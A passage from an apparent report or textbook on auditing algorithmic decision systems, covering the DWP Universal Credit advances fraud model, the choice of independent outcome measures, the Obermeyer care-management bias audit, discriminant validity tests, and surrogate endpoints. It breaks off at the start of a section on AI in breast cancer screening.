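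Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment, and those who can't manage until then can ask for an advance, which they later repay. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament, the most senior official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) recalls around 100,000 fraudulent requests for advances over 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million (Schofield, 2025).

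The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that DWP has used a machine-learning model since May 2022 to score requests for Universal Credit advances. When a score is above a threshold, DWP holds the payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request. DWP's entry in the government's algorithm register, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, gives the target as "historic Advances outcome data", so the model is trained on what happened to earlier requests.

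DWP defends the model by saying that a flagged request is about three times as likely to be fraudulent as one from a random control group. It also says that the model saved £4.4 million in the three years to March 2025, and that caseworkers refused around 7,000 requests the model had flagged. It adds that flagged applicants whom caseworkers approved typically received their money one day later than applicants whom no fraud control had stopped.

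The savings are small beside the £0.8 billion that DWP pays out in advances each year, and the National Audit Office reports that the department has no estimate of what the model costs. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes a researcher at the Public Law Project, a legal charity, who questions whether the tool is proportionate given these figures. Schofield replies in effect that the model is one of several controls, which together prevented much more fraud than the model caught directly. That is plausible, but DWP has no random checking program to measure fraud in advances, and its estimates of £20 million to £85 million for 2021/22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024/25 overlap.

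DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, gives the "three times" figure as 2.9 and says that the control group combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the control group were high-risk requests, its fraud rate would be at least half the rate among flagged requests, and the ratio could not exceed 2. Presumably DWP took the same fraction of each group, which would make the control group an ordinary random sample.

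Estimating how many flagged people are innocent requires the underlying fraud rate as well as the ratio. If fraud made up 7.5% of requests, which is the top of DWP's range as a share of the money, about 22% of flagged requests would be fraudulent (2.9 times 7.5%) and nearly four in five flagged applicants would be genuine. This is only a rough guide, since DWP's range counts pounds rather than people, includes honest error and covers advances paid rather than requested.

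DWP could settle the matter by publishing the number of requests the model flags. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what share of the referrals proved correct. The minister gave neither figure and replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The reply may be literally accurate, because the advances model refers requests to a caseworker for review.

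### Who gets flagged

The fairness assessment compares groups by how likely the model is to flag a request and how likely a caseworker is to refuse a flagged request. A value of 1 means the likelihood is the same as in the comparison group.

| Group | Flagged | Refused once flagged | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Aged 35–44 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Aged 35–44 |
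| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Aged 35–44 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 | Aged 35–44 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | UK nationals |
| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 | Single claimants |
| Reported an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | No reported illness |

The clearest problem is with older applicants. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, yet caseworkers were much less likely to find a reason to refuse them. The startling figure for those aged 66 and over comes from only 0.1% of the data, because few people of that age can claim Universal Credit. DWP accepts that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups and has promised to retrain it.

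DWP treats two ratios on the same side of 1 as a good result, so it passed the figures for couples. This rule is too generous. The model flagged couples slightly less often than single people, but flagged couples were only about a quarter as likely as flagged single people to have their requests refused. Flagged couples are therefore more likely to be genuine, and the gap is wider than in any other comparison except the one for people aged 66 and over.

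Non-UK nationals are a harder case because DWP counts a flag as correct whenever a caseworker refuses payment. Flagged requests from non-UK nationals ended in refusal about as often as those from UK nationals, which could mean that the model was finding real fraud at the same rate in both groups. But someone who has just moved to the country may have trouble producing a tenancy agreement or bank statements, and DWP would count a refusal for lack of evidence as fraud correctly spotted. The model also learns from the outcomes of these reviews.

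*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) reports that the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, examined the model and took no further action. The IMA was satisfied, partly because of classified information, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that DWP has effective safeguards. This finding is reassuring about DWP's intentions, but it doesn't explain the 2.27 figure, because a model that doesn't use nationality can still flag foreigners more often if other details of a claim correlate with nationality.

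Nobody knows whether there are disparities for most other groups, because age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law that DWP could test. Too few flagged applicants had answered its optional equality questions to test the rest. An earlier internal analysis had also found disparities by disability and marital status, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

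### What DWP has not measured

Together, the fairness assessment, the register entry and Schofield's letter partly cover some of the outcomes that a search would find.

| Outcome | What DWP has published | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Payment delay | A median of one day for flagged requests that a caseworker approved | How long the slowest cases took |
| Hardship | No figure | Missed rent, skipped meals, borrowing |
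| Wrongful refusal | About 7,000 refusals, all counted as correct | How many of those people were entitled to the money |
| Abandoned claims | No figure | How many genuine applicants gave up when asked for evidence |
| Deterrence | A claim that DWP's controls together prevented more fraud | How many fraudsters, and how many genuine claimants, never applied |

The median doesn't show how long the slowest payments take. If 60 people in 100 received their money the next day and the other 40 waited three weeks, the median would still be one day. People who ask for an advance have usually run short already, so the longest waits are the most likely to lead to unpaid rent. Refusal is worse than delay. DWP's figures imply savings of about £630 per refused request, and a genuine applicant who loses a similar sum may have nothing to replace it until the first regular payment arrives.

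Abandoned claims need particular care because they can be mistaken for successes. The National Audit Office notes that DWP's estimate of the total savings from its counter-fraud work includes an assumption about people who seem to have closed their claims after the department started looking into them. Some of these people will have been committing fraud and feared being caught. Others may have been entitled to the money but unable to face the paperwork, and the assumption could count their lost benefits as savings.

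The model's design makes it difficult to find wrongful refusals through appeals. DWP does not tell caseworkers that a referral came from the model, which is a sensible precaution against their deferring to it, and it has no separate appeal route. An applicant may therefore win an appeal without anyone connecting the mistake to the model, unless DWP matches its appeal records to the model's logs.

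DWP has reasonable arguments for using the model. It has a duty to protect public money. The alternative it describes is to demand evidence from everybody, as it did when it required all claimants to attend an appointment before it paid an advance. Checking only the riskiest requests spares most genuine applicants that trouble. A person makes every decision, and an applicant who is refused can ask again. Stopping a false payment early can also save a claimant from debt. DWP withholds technical details because it believes fraudsters would use them.

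There are good reasons to prefer a selective check to a universal one, but they are weaker reasons for not finding out what happens to the people it selects. A follow-up survey of refused applicants would not help fraudsters, and neither would publishing how long the slowest tenth of approvals took. Random audit samples could help measure outcomes for people the model never flags.

On 10 July 2026, DWP wrote to Parliament about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) appeared on 3 September. An auditor starting work on the model now should check that assessment against the five outcomes in the table.

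The same outcomes will matter more if DWP extends its use of AI. It is testing a model to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The stakes are higher than with advances, because a claimant who misses the two-week deadline for sending evidence can have the whole benefit suspended. So far, DWP has picked claims for these reviews by simple rules or at random. Researchers at York Law School have studied how claimants experience the reviews, and their September 2026 report is on the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* page. An auditor could use that work to list the outcomes, then measure them before the new model goes live.

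## Choosing an independent outcome measure

An auditor who suspects that checks on benefit advances cause hardship must choose how to measure hardship. Rent arrears, food bank visits and survey answers would each identify different people, so the choice of measure can determine the audit's result.

### Six tests for a measure

A good measure of an omitted outcome meets six conditions:

1. It reflects the construct. When the number gets worse, the thing people care about has probably got worse too.
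2. Its records come from neither the system nor the decisions the system drives.
3. Whoever records it does so in the same way for every group.
4. The system could plausibly affect it.
5. It happens often enough to study.
6. Someone other than the operator can obtain it.

An auditor can also use the chain of events drawn to look for harms to check the fourth condition. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) starts its chain with an organisation's staff and money and ends it with long-term results. If nobody can trace a path from the score to the outcome, an auditor who found no effect would learn little about the system.

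To find out whether more of the clinic's patients are seriously declining, an auditor could count deaths in the national register, count new council home care packages, or pay outsiders to assess patients at home.

| | Deaths | New home care | Home assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects serious decline | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Independent of the system | Yes | No, nurses often make the referral | Yes, if assessors don't know the scores |
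| Same recording for all groups | Yes | No, some families cope alone and never apply | Mostly, though some patients will refuse |
| System could affect it | Weakly | Yes | Yes |
| Frequent enough | No | Yes | Just about |
| Available to an outsider | Yes | Yes, from the council | Yes, at a price |

The death register has the cleanest records, but it is the least useful here. Suppose about 30 patients die each year on each list of 1,000. As a rough rule for uncommon events, chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference between two equal groups if the difference is more than twice the square root of the total number of cases. With 60 deaths, that is 2 × √60, or about 15. Few people would expect a change in nurses' visits to cause 15 extra deaths, so a real effect could go undetected.

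The council's records have a more serious fault. A housebound patient who loses the nurse also loses the person most likely to ask the council for help, so the records could show less decline among these patients even when they are declining more.

Home assessments work best, but they still need more patients than one clinic has. They showed 75 cases of serious decline on one list and 60 on the other, a gap of 15, when the rule of thumb requires about 23. If the same difference continued, three years of data or three similar clinics would be just about enough to tell the lists apart.

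When an outcome is rare, auditors can usually wait for more cases or combine sites. A measure that isn't independent is much harder to fix, because collecting more data only repeats the same error. This is why researchers have checked child-protection scores against hospital injuries, which doctors record for reasons unrelated to the scores.

### The care-management audit

The best-known audit of this kind is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), in which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software much like the clinic's. American health systems use this commercial product to help choose patients for care-management programs, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. The vendor was Optum, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*.

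The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical cost over the next year. It used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past spending, but did not use race. Cost seemed a reasonable target, since the programs are partly meant to save money. It was also a common one in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

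Obermeyer and colleagues obtained records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, many of them covered for more than one year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The researchers had each patient's score and insurance claims, as well as diagnoses and laboratory results from medical records, which gave them measures of health that the algorithm did not predict.

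Their test was whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. If *R* is the score, *H* is a measure of health in the following year and E is an average, an unbiased score would satisfy

E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, White]

The algorithm did well on the same comparison for cost. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A bias audit that used cost, the algorithm's own target, would have found little wrong.

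The results for illness were different. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, worse kidney function, more anaemia and higher cholesterol than White patients with the same scores.

Both sets of results are possible because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. For a given number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Some may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, and some have less trust in doctors or receive worse treatment from them. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

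The program's nurses could have changed the illnesses that the researchers were measuring, which would have made the measure less independent. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

### From 17.7% to 46.5%

The researchers ran a simulation to express the gap in terms of places. They compared the White patient just above the 97th percentile with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the next pair was equally ill. The swaps raised the share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

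The second figure shows how large the gap was. It is not a forecast, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance, and only ever swapped a White patient for a Black one. To get an idea of what a better algorithm might do, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data with different targets, and tested them on patients whose records they had held back. The table shows the share of each outcome that fell on the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

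| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients and captured about 40% more illness. The new model captured roughly a quarter less total cost than the first, but almost as much avoidable cost, which comes from emergency visits and hospital stays. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent expensive emergencies would therefore lose little by predicting illness, and might do better still by predicting avoidable cost.

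Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health from each band would have given 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the vendor, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The vendor and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. But the count of chronic conditions was now a less independent check, because the new target itself included health, and blood tests would have been a better one.

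### What the audit did not show

The audit compared how ill patients were when they had the same score. It did not show that the algorithm made anybody's health worse, or that changing the target would make anybody healthier. Inferring an effect on health requires assuming that the sickest patients gain the most from extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues state that health systems make this assumption. It could fail if, for example, a patient with one neglected condition would gain more than a patient whose five conditions are already under control.

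The laboratory results suggest that the stakes were high. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate from other research that the gap in blood pressure corresponds to a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the gap in blood sugar to a 30% difference. But both measures are surrogates for survival, and the calculation concerns how ill the patients were, so it cannot show how many deaths better targeting would prevent.

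Showing an effect on health would require a different kind of study. Liu and colleagues describe one from education, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising program raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The care-management audit includes no such trial. Its tests of the new target used past data, and it reports the vendor's future release only as a goal.

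### Work since 2019

*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that bias from a badly measured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds and probably occurs well beyond health care.

Giving a model more information can make its selections worse when it is trained to predict cost rather than health. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the hospital's data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. One model used 150 pieces of information about each patient, and the other used 128, leaving out demographics and past spending. At every program size, the simpler model found more of the patients who would go on to have at least three chronic diseases and enrolled more Black patients.

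Past spending helps predict future spending partly because it reflects how easily patients can get care. An evaluation against the system's own objective would normally rank the model with more information higher, because it predicts cost better. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out a piece of information generally improves predictions of the true outcome when, among otherwise similar patients, that information is associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse.

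Checking alternative targets also takes less data than it used to. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method called AEquity on the care-management data. AEquity compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, and could identify the least biased target using only 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

Researchers disagree about the best remedy. Obermeyer and colleagues think changing the target is enough, without statistical constraints that force results for different groups closer together. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* (2023) that popular constraints of this kind often leave marginalised groups worse off. But Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) proposes a constrained method for the formula that pays Medicare Advantage plans,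 which account for more than $450 billion of American health spending a year. A payment formula has a good reason to predict cost, so changing its target is a less obvious solution than in the case Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

### Do several measures agree?

The care-management result would be weaker if it relied only on the number of chronic conditions. Patients get a diagnosis only if they see a doctor, and White patients in the study made more outpatient visits, 4.94 a year compared with 4.31 for Black patients. Missed diagnoses would probably make Black patients look healthier than they were, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

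The blood tests help because their errors have different causes from errors in doctors' diagnoses. A doctor may overlook diabetes, but a high blood sugar reading does not depend on the doctor's opinion. When measures with different weaknesses agree, a shared mistake is a less likely explanation. Agreement between total cost and hospital cost would be much less convincing, because both come from the same bills.

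A high correlation is not enough to justify a measure. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a measure of illness. This is true if the check looks only at the whole population, because sicker people do cost more on average. Comparing the relation between cost and illness across groups reveals the fault, so auditors should routinely make that comparison when choosing a measure.

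### Negative control outcomes

A **negative control outcome** is one that the system should not predict or affect. If an audit finds an effect on it, something is wrong with the audit. For example, *Comparative effectiveness of two first-line, ICI-based regimens for advanced HCC*, a study of immunotherapy for liver cancer, also compared how often patients developed knee arthritis. Neither treatment should affect that rate, so a difference would have suggested that the two groups of patients were not comparable.

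At the clinic, an auditor who had only medical records might use new cataract diagnoses to check whether nurse visits affect what gets recorded. A nurse's visits can't cause or prevent a cataract, but a nurse may notice one. Suppose 8% of the patients whom nurses visit have a new cataract diagnosis during the year, compared with 5% of similar patients without visits. The nurses may be noticing more of everything, in which case the records will also exaggerate serious decline among visited patients.

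*Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper from 2026, recommends deciding in advance which bias to look for and which way it should shift the results. The auditor then lists what might cause that bias and looks for an outcome that shares those causes but that the system cannot influence. Without this preparation, an auditor can too easily explain away an awkward result.

The visited patients might have more cataracts because they are older, and the 8% alone is not enough to tell whether the cause is age or closer attention. *Negative controls* warns that negative-control checks can raise false alarms and can also miss a bias, for instance when two biases cancel out. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (2025) adds that closer attention matters less for severe outcomes. People can live with an undiagnosed cataract for years, but somebody will usually notice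 when a patient can no longer get out of bed. The clinic's figures for serious decline are therefore probably less distorted than its figures for cataracts.

### Coston's test of discriminant validity

Auditors can also check the score itself for **discriminant validity**, the requirement that a score predict what it is meant to predict better than things it should not predict. For example, a score for academic promise should predict success at law school better than it predicts an applicant's race. Coston published a statistical test for discriminant validity in January 2026.

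The test needs at least one permissible proxy, which is a reasonable stand-in for the true outcome, and one impermissible proxy, such as race. It also needs a loss, which is a penalty for a poor prediction. The common log loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to what happened. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%.

Let *f*(*X*) be the score, *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ the permissible proxies, *Ỹ* the impermissible one and *ℓ* the loss. **Loss discriminance** holds when

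E[*ℓ*(*Ỹ*, *f*(*X*))] > E[*ℓ*(*Y*ⱼ, *f*(*X*))] for every *j* from 1 to *m*

In words, the score does worse on average at predicting the impermissible proxy than at predicting any of the permissible ones. The procedure goes like this:

1. Choose the proxies, and an acceptable risk of wrongly passing a score, usually 5%.
2. Using one part of the data, convert the score into a probability for each outcome separately.
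3. On fresh data, calculate each person's loss for each outcome.
4. Rank the losses within each person from smallest to largest, and average the rank of the impermissible proxy.
5. Shuffle the losses among the outcomes within each person many times. If the average rank is hardly ever as high after shuffling as it was in the real data, the score passes.

If there is only one permissible proxy, the auditor can replace the ranking and shuffling with a standard test on the paired differences in loss. An auditor who tests several scores or several impermissible proxies also needs a stricter threshold, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

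A pass is evidence that the score does not mainly predict the impermissible proxy, but a failure is inconclusive because the auditor may just have had too little data.

Coston tried the test on a model that used law school applicants' test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted worse than all three proxies for 45.7% of applicants. It failed for race, which was predicted better than all three for 91%. A second version, trained to make applicants' race harder for another model to predict, also failed.

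The result for race needs some care because 93% of the applicants in the data were white, and lopsided outcomes are easy to predict. A score that is the same for everyone is useless, but its average log loss is only about 0.25 when 93% of people fall on one side of an outcome, compared with 0.69 when the outcome splits people evenly. By this measure, even a useless score predicts race better than it predicts grades.

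Another of Coston's results suggests that this matters in practice. The model also failed the test for family income, with the top 8% of families as the impermissible group. Yet when one applicant from that group was compared with one from outside it, the model scored the richer applicant higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. For race, the figure was 89%, compared with 63% for the grades that the model was trained on. Those two percentages are a good reason to worry about race, and they are better evidence than the failed test.

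The same arithmetic could also let a bad score pass. In the clinic, about 6% of patients go into serious decline, while the sexes are roughly equal in number. A useless score would have a loss of about 0.23 for decline and 0.69 for sex, so it would pass easily. This is a serious problem for auditors because omitted outcomes are often rare. A simple safeguard is to run the test on random numbers as well. If they pass, the real score's pass is very little evidence that the score is useful.

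Coston's second case was the court risk score COMPAS, with data from Broward County, Florida. The permissible proxy was a new arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS failed clearly for age, so the test could not establish that the score does more than pick out young defendants. But fewer than a third of the defendants were under 25, and this imbalance probably explains part of the failure. For race, the score narrowly missed the threshold, with a *p*-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025.

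Even if the COMPAS score passed the test by predicting arrests much better than it predicts age or race, arrests could still be a poor measure of crime. Coston stresses this and also points out that the data include only defendants who were free to reoffend, whereas courts use the score on all defendants.

### The alternative is a proxy too

An operator can fairly object that the auditor's measure is also flawed. Chronic conditions, blood tests and home assessments are all imperfect measures of need, so the operator may ask why the auditor's measure should take precedence over theirs.

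How much an imperfect outcome measure distorts a comparison between groups depends on where its errors come from. Suppose 20% of a clinic's mobile patients and 20% of its housebound patients go into serious decline. Hospital admissions pick up 90% of the cases among mobile patients but only 30% among housebound ones, giving measured rates of 18% and 6%. Family doctors' notes pick up 90% and 70%, giving 18% and 14%. The notes still underestimate decline among housebound patients, but by much less. An auditor who knows that the notes undercount decline can also say that the true rate for housebound patients is probably higher than 14%.

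If no proxy could be good enough to criticise a system, the operator's own accuracy figures would be worthless, because they rely on a proxy too.

Replacing one outcome measure with another does not remove an error that every available measure shares. Arrests, charges and convictions all begin with the police, so switching between them still misses crimes that the police never discover. An auditor may then have to collect new data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small part of the population when measuring it for everyone would cost too much.

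When no independent measure of the outcome is available, an auditor can test how much the conclusion depends on assumptions about it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony cases from one American county. They could not observe who committed another crime, so they simulated it, varying how likely people arrested in heavily policed areas were to reoffend compared with others of the same age and record. A model that ignored location predicted crime better if those people were less likely to reoffend, but a model that used location did better if they were sufficiently more likely to. Nobody could tell from the records which assumption was right, so anyone who recommends one of the models should state the assumption behind it.

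### Who should choose the measure

The operator knows the data best and can explain, for example, that a code changed meaning in March or that one office never fills in a certain field. It also has to deal with the burden of measurement. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 15 data scientists in health care and education, describes a developer of maths software who did not want schools to run extra tests because pupils would lose learning time.

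The same interviews give reasons not to let operators choose the measure. Several participants had firm minimums for accuracy but were flexible about whether a target measured the right thing. One suggested judging university applicants by whether their grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had done so. A participant who worked on diabetes favoured heart problems over kidney problems as a target because models could predict heart problems better. These compromises are sensible ways to finish a project with limited data, but an independent measure is supposed to show what is lost through them.

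*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between the private objective of an algorithm's designer and the social welfare that a policymaker cares about. A regulator can insist on measuring outcomes that matter to the public, even when they earn the designer nothing. It can also require every hospital to use the same measure, which makes comparisons possible. However, when there is a single official measure, operators soon start aiming at it.

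The people affected by a system are the best judges of what matters, as patients with arthritis showed when they got fatigue added to researchers' lists of outcomes. They are no better placed than others to judge whether a diagnosis code or a blood test is more reliable. They may also disagree with one another. For example, housebound patients and frequent hospital users could reasonably want different things from the clinic's nurses.

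An auditor is usually better placed to make the technical choice, but auditors also have an incentive to look for dramatic findings, which attract attention. If an auditor tries 20 unrelated measures on a harmless system, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

A sensible division is for affected people to help choose the construct and for the auditor to choose the measure. The operator can comment on the quality of the data but should not have a veto, and a regulator can set a minimum list for its sector. The auditor should publish the choice and the reasons for it before anyone sees the results, so that an operator who thinks the measure is unfair has to object while nobody knows whom it will favour. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, from Chicago Booth's Center for Applied AI, similarly advises describing the ideal target before working with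 the data.

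## Using an early or indirect outcome in place of the final one

Even a well-chosen outcome can take years to measure. Breast cancer screening is meant to prevent deaths, but a woman whose cancer goes unnoticed today may live for another ten years. By then the hospital will have replaced the software, probably more than once. Auditors who need an answer sooner have to use a surrogate outcome, such as the number of cancers found, and justify using it to draw conclusions about deaths.

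Medicine has the most experience of this problem. US regulators relied on surrogate outcomes for about 60% of the new drugs and biological treatments they approved over the past two decades, according to *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, 2026), written by a task force of the international health economics society ISPOR. Health technology assessment bodies often need more from a surrogate than regulators do, because they have to judge whether a treatment is worth its price. To do that, they need to predict how much longer or better patients will live, and a better blood test result alone is not enough to predict this.

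### Drugs that improved the surrogate and raised deaths

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Researchers first gave each patient one or more of the drugs and used a portable monitor to see whether the extra beats became rarer. They did in about three quarters of patients, and only those patients went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo. The main trial therefore included only patients in whom the drugs could improve the surrogate outcome.

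The researchers stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, earlier than planned. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Irregular heartbeats killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on the placebo, although doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent such deaths.

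Statisticians call this the **surrogate paradox**. A treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with a better surrogate generally do better, yet the treatment makes the final outcome worse. This can happen when the treatment also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. The drugs presumably harmed damaged hearts in some other way that outweighed the benefit of fewer extra beats, though the researchers could not explain how when they reported the deaths.

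The result led to a boxed warning against giving flecainide to patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the finding to heart conditions the trial did not study. Evidence against a surrogate, like evidence for one, may apply only to certain patients and treatments.

### Three levels of evidence

Most HTA bodies sort the evidence for a surrogate into three levels, with level 1 the strongest.

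| Level | Evidence | For the heart drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Biological plausibility | Experts can explain how the surrogate leads to the outcome | Extra beats might set off a fatal rhythm |
| 2. Individual-level association | People with a better surrogate have better outcomes | Patients with fewer extra beats died less often |
| 1. Trial-level association | Across several trials, a larger effect on the surrogate predicts a larger effect on the outcome | Missing |

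The evidence at levels 2 and 3 looked good for the heart drugs but was misleading. Level 2 compares different people, and those with fewer extra beats may have had healthier hearts. A drug that makes an unhealthy heart beat more regularly does not necessarily make it healthy.

The same distinction applies to the clinic whose software ranks patients for nurses' visits. Suppose the clinic can't wait a year to count cases of serious decline, so after three months it checks whether each patient can stand up from a chair unaided. Patients who fail this test will probably decline more often, which is level 2 evidence. To get level 1 evidence, the clinic would need results from several clinics that had changed how they allocate nurses and had measured both outcomes.

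An early attempt to define a good surrogate came from the statistician Ross Prentice in 1989. Let *T* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the final outcome. Besides requiring that the treatment affect both *S* and *Y* and that *S* help predict *Y*, the **Prentice condition** is that

P(*Y* | *S*, *T*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

This means that once you know someone's surrogate result, knowing their treatment doesn't help you predict their outcome any better. In the clinic, patients with the same chair test result would need to have the same risk of serious decline whether the software or the nurses had allocated the visits. The condition would fail if visiting nurses also caught infections early, because that could prevent a decline without changing anyone's chair test result.

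Checking the Prentice condition is a good way to look for effects that bypass the surrogate. But Bujkiewicz and colleagues point out that methods relying on a single trial have serious limitations, and they prefer to compare effects across many trials. The two approaches can disagree about statins. These drugs reduce inflammation as well as cholesterol, so cholesterol does not account for all their effects and the Prentice condition probably fails. Yet across statin trials, larger reductions in cholesterol have predicted larger gains in survival.

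### How large an improvement is enough

Even a surrogate with good trial-level evidence gives uncertain predictions. The **surrogate threshold effect** is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a worthwhile effect on the final outcome after allowing for that uncertainty.

Suppose twenty clinics have each compared two ways of allocating nurses. Across those clinics, every 10 fewer patients per 1,000 who fail the chair test go with 4 fewer cases of serious decline, and the prediction for a new clinic could be wrong by 12 cases either way. (In practice this margin would be wider for unusually large or small effects.)

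| Fewer failed chair tests | Predicted fall in serious decline | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 4 more cases to 20 fewer |
| 30 | 12 | No change to 24 fewer |
| 40 | 16 | 4 to 28 fewer |

If the clinic only wants to be confident that its patients are no worse off, the threshold is 30. If the software must lead to at least 4 fewer cases to justify its cost, the threshold is 40. A clinic could truthfully report a "significant improvement" of 20 on the chair test while its patients were declining more often.

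### What the ISPOR task force recommends

One way to estimate a trial-level association is to plot each trial's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the final outcome and fit a line. Bujkiewicz and colleagues call simple unweighted regression unsuitable for this because it treats both effects as if they were measured exactly. Weighting trials by the precision of their final-outcome estimates helps, but still ignores the error in the surrogate estimates.

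When both effects come from the same patients, chance can make them look related. If one group happens to contain healthier people, it will look better on both measures. The task force therefore recommends a multivariate meta-analysis, which estimates the two effects together and allows for the errors in each and the correlation between those errors. Ideally, analysts would have every patient's records from many randomised trials, though published summaries can be enough for the trial-level part. When there are few relevant trials, Bayesian models can use some information from related treatments without assuming that they all work the same way. Routine health records can supplement trials but are a questionable replacement for them.

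Health technology assessment bodies disagree on how to judge whether an early or indirect outcome can stand in for the final one. Germany's IQWiG sets a minimum correlation between the two, while guidance written for England's NICE suggests that analysts may not need a cut-off and should focus on the predictions of the final outcome and their uncertainty. NICE's approach seems more useful to an auditor, because a clinic that sees a very large improvement in the early outcome can accept a weaker correlation than one that sees a small improvement.

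Companies often skip this work. Few of the appraisals that the task force examined used level 1 evidence in their economic models, and manufacturers frequently said that the data were too limited. That excuse is partly fair, because the analysis needs many trials that have followed patients to the final outcome, and a new kind of drug may have none. As a result, health systems regularly pay for benefits inferred from weaker evidence.

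Health technology assessment (HTA) bodies have some sensible ways to proceed when the link between an early or indirect outcome and survival has not been well validated. They can check how the economic case changes if the treatment has no effect on survival. They can work out how strong the link would have to be for the treatment to be worth its price, and ask experts whether a link that strong is believable. They can also pay for the treatment on condition that the company continues to follow patients. A public body could do all of this for a decision system, which will almost never come with a collection of past trials.

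### AI in breast cancer screening

In European screening programs, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. Software that helps them could affect several outcomes, and the ones that matter most take the longest to measure.

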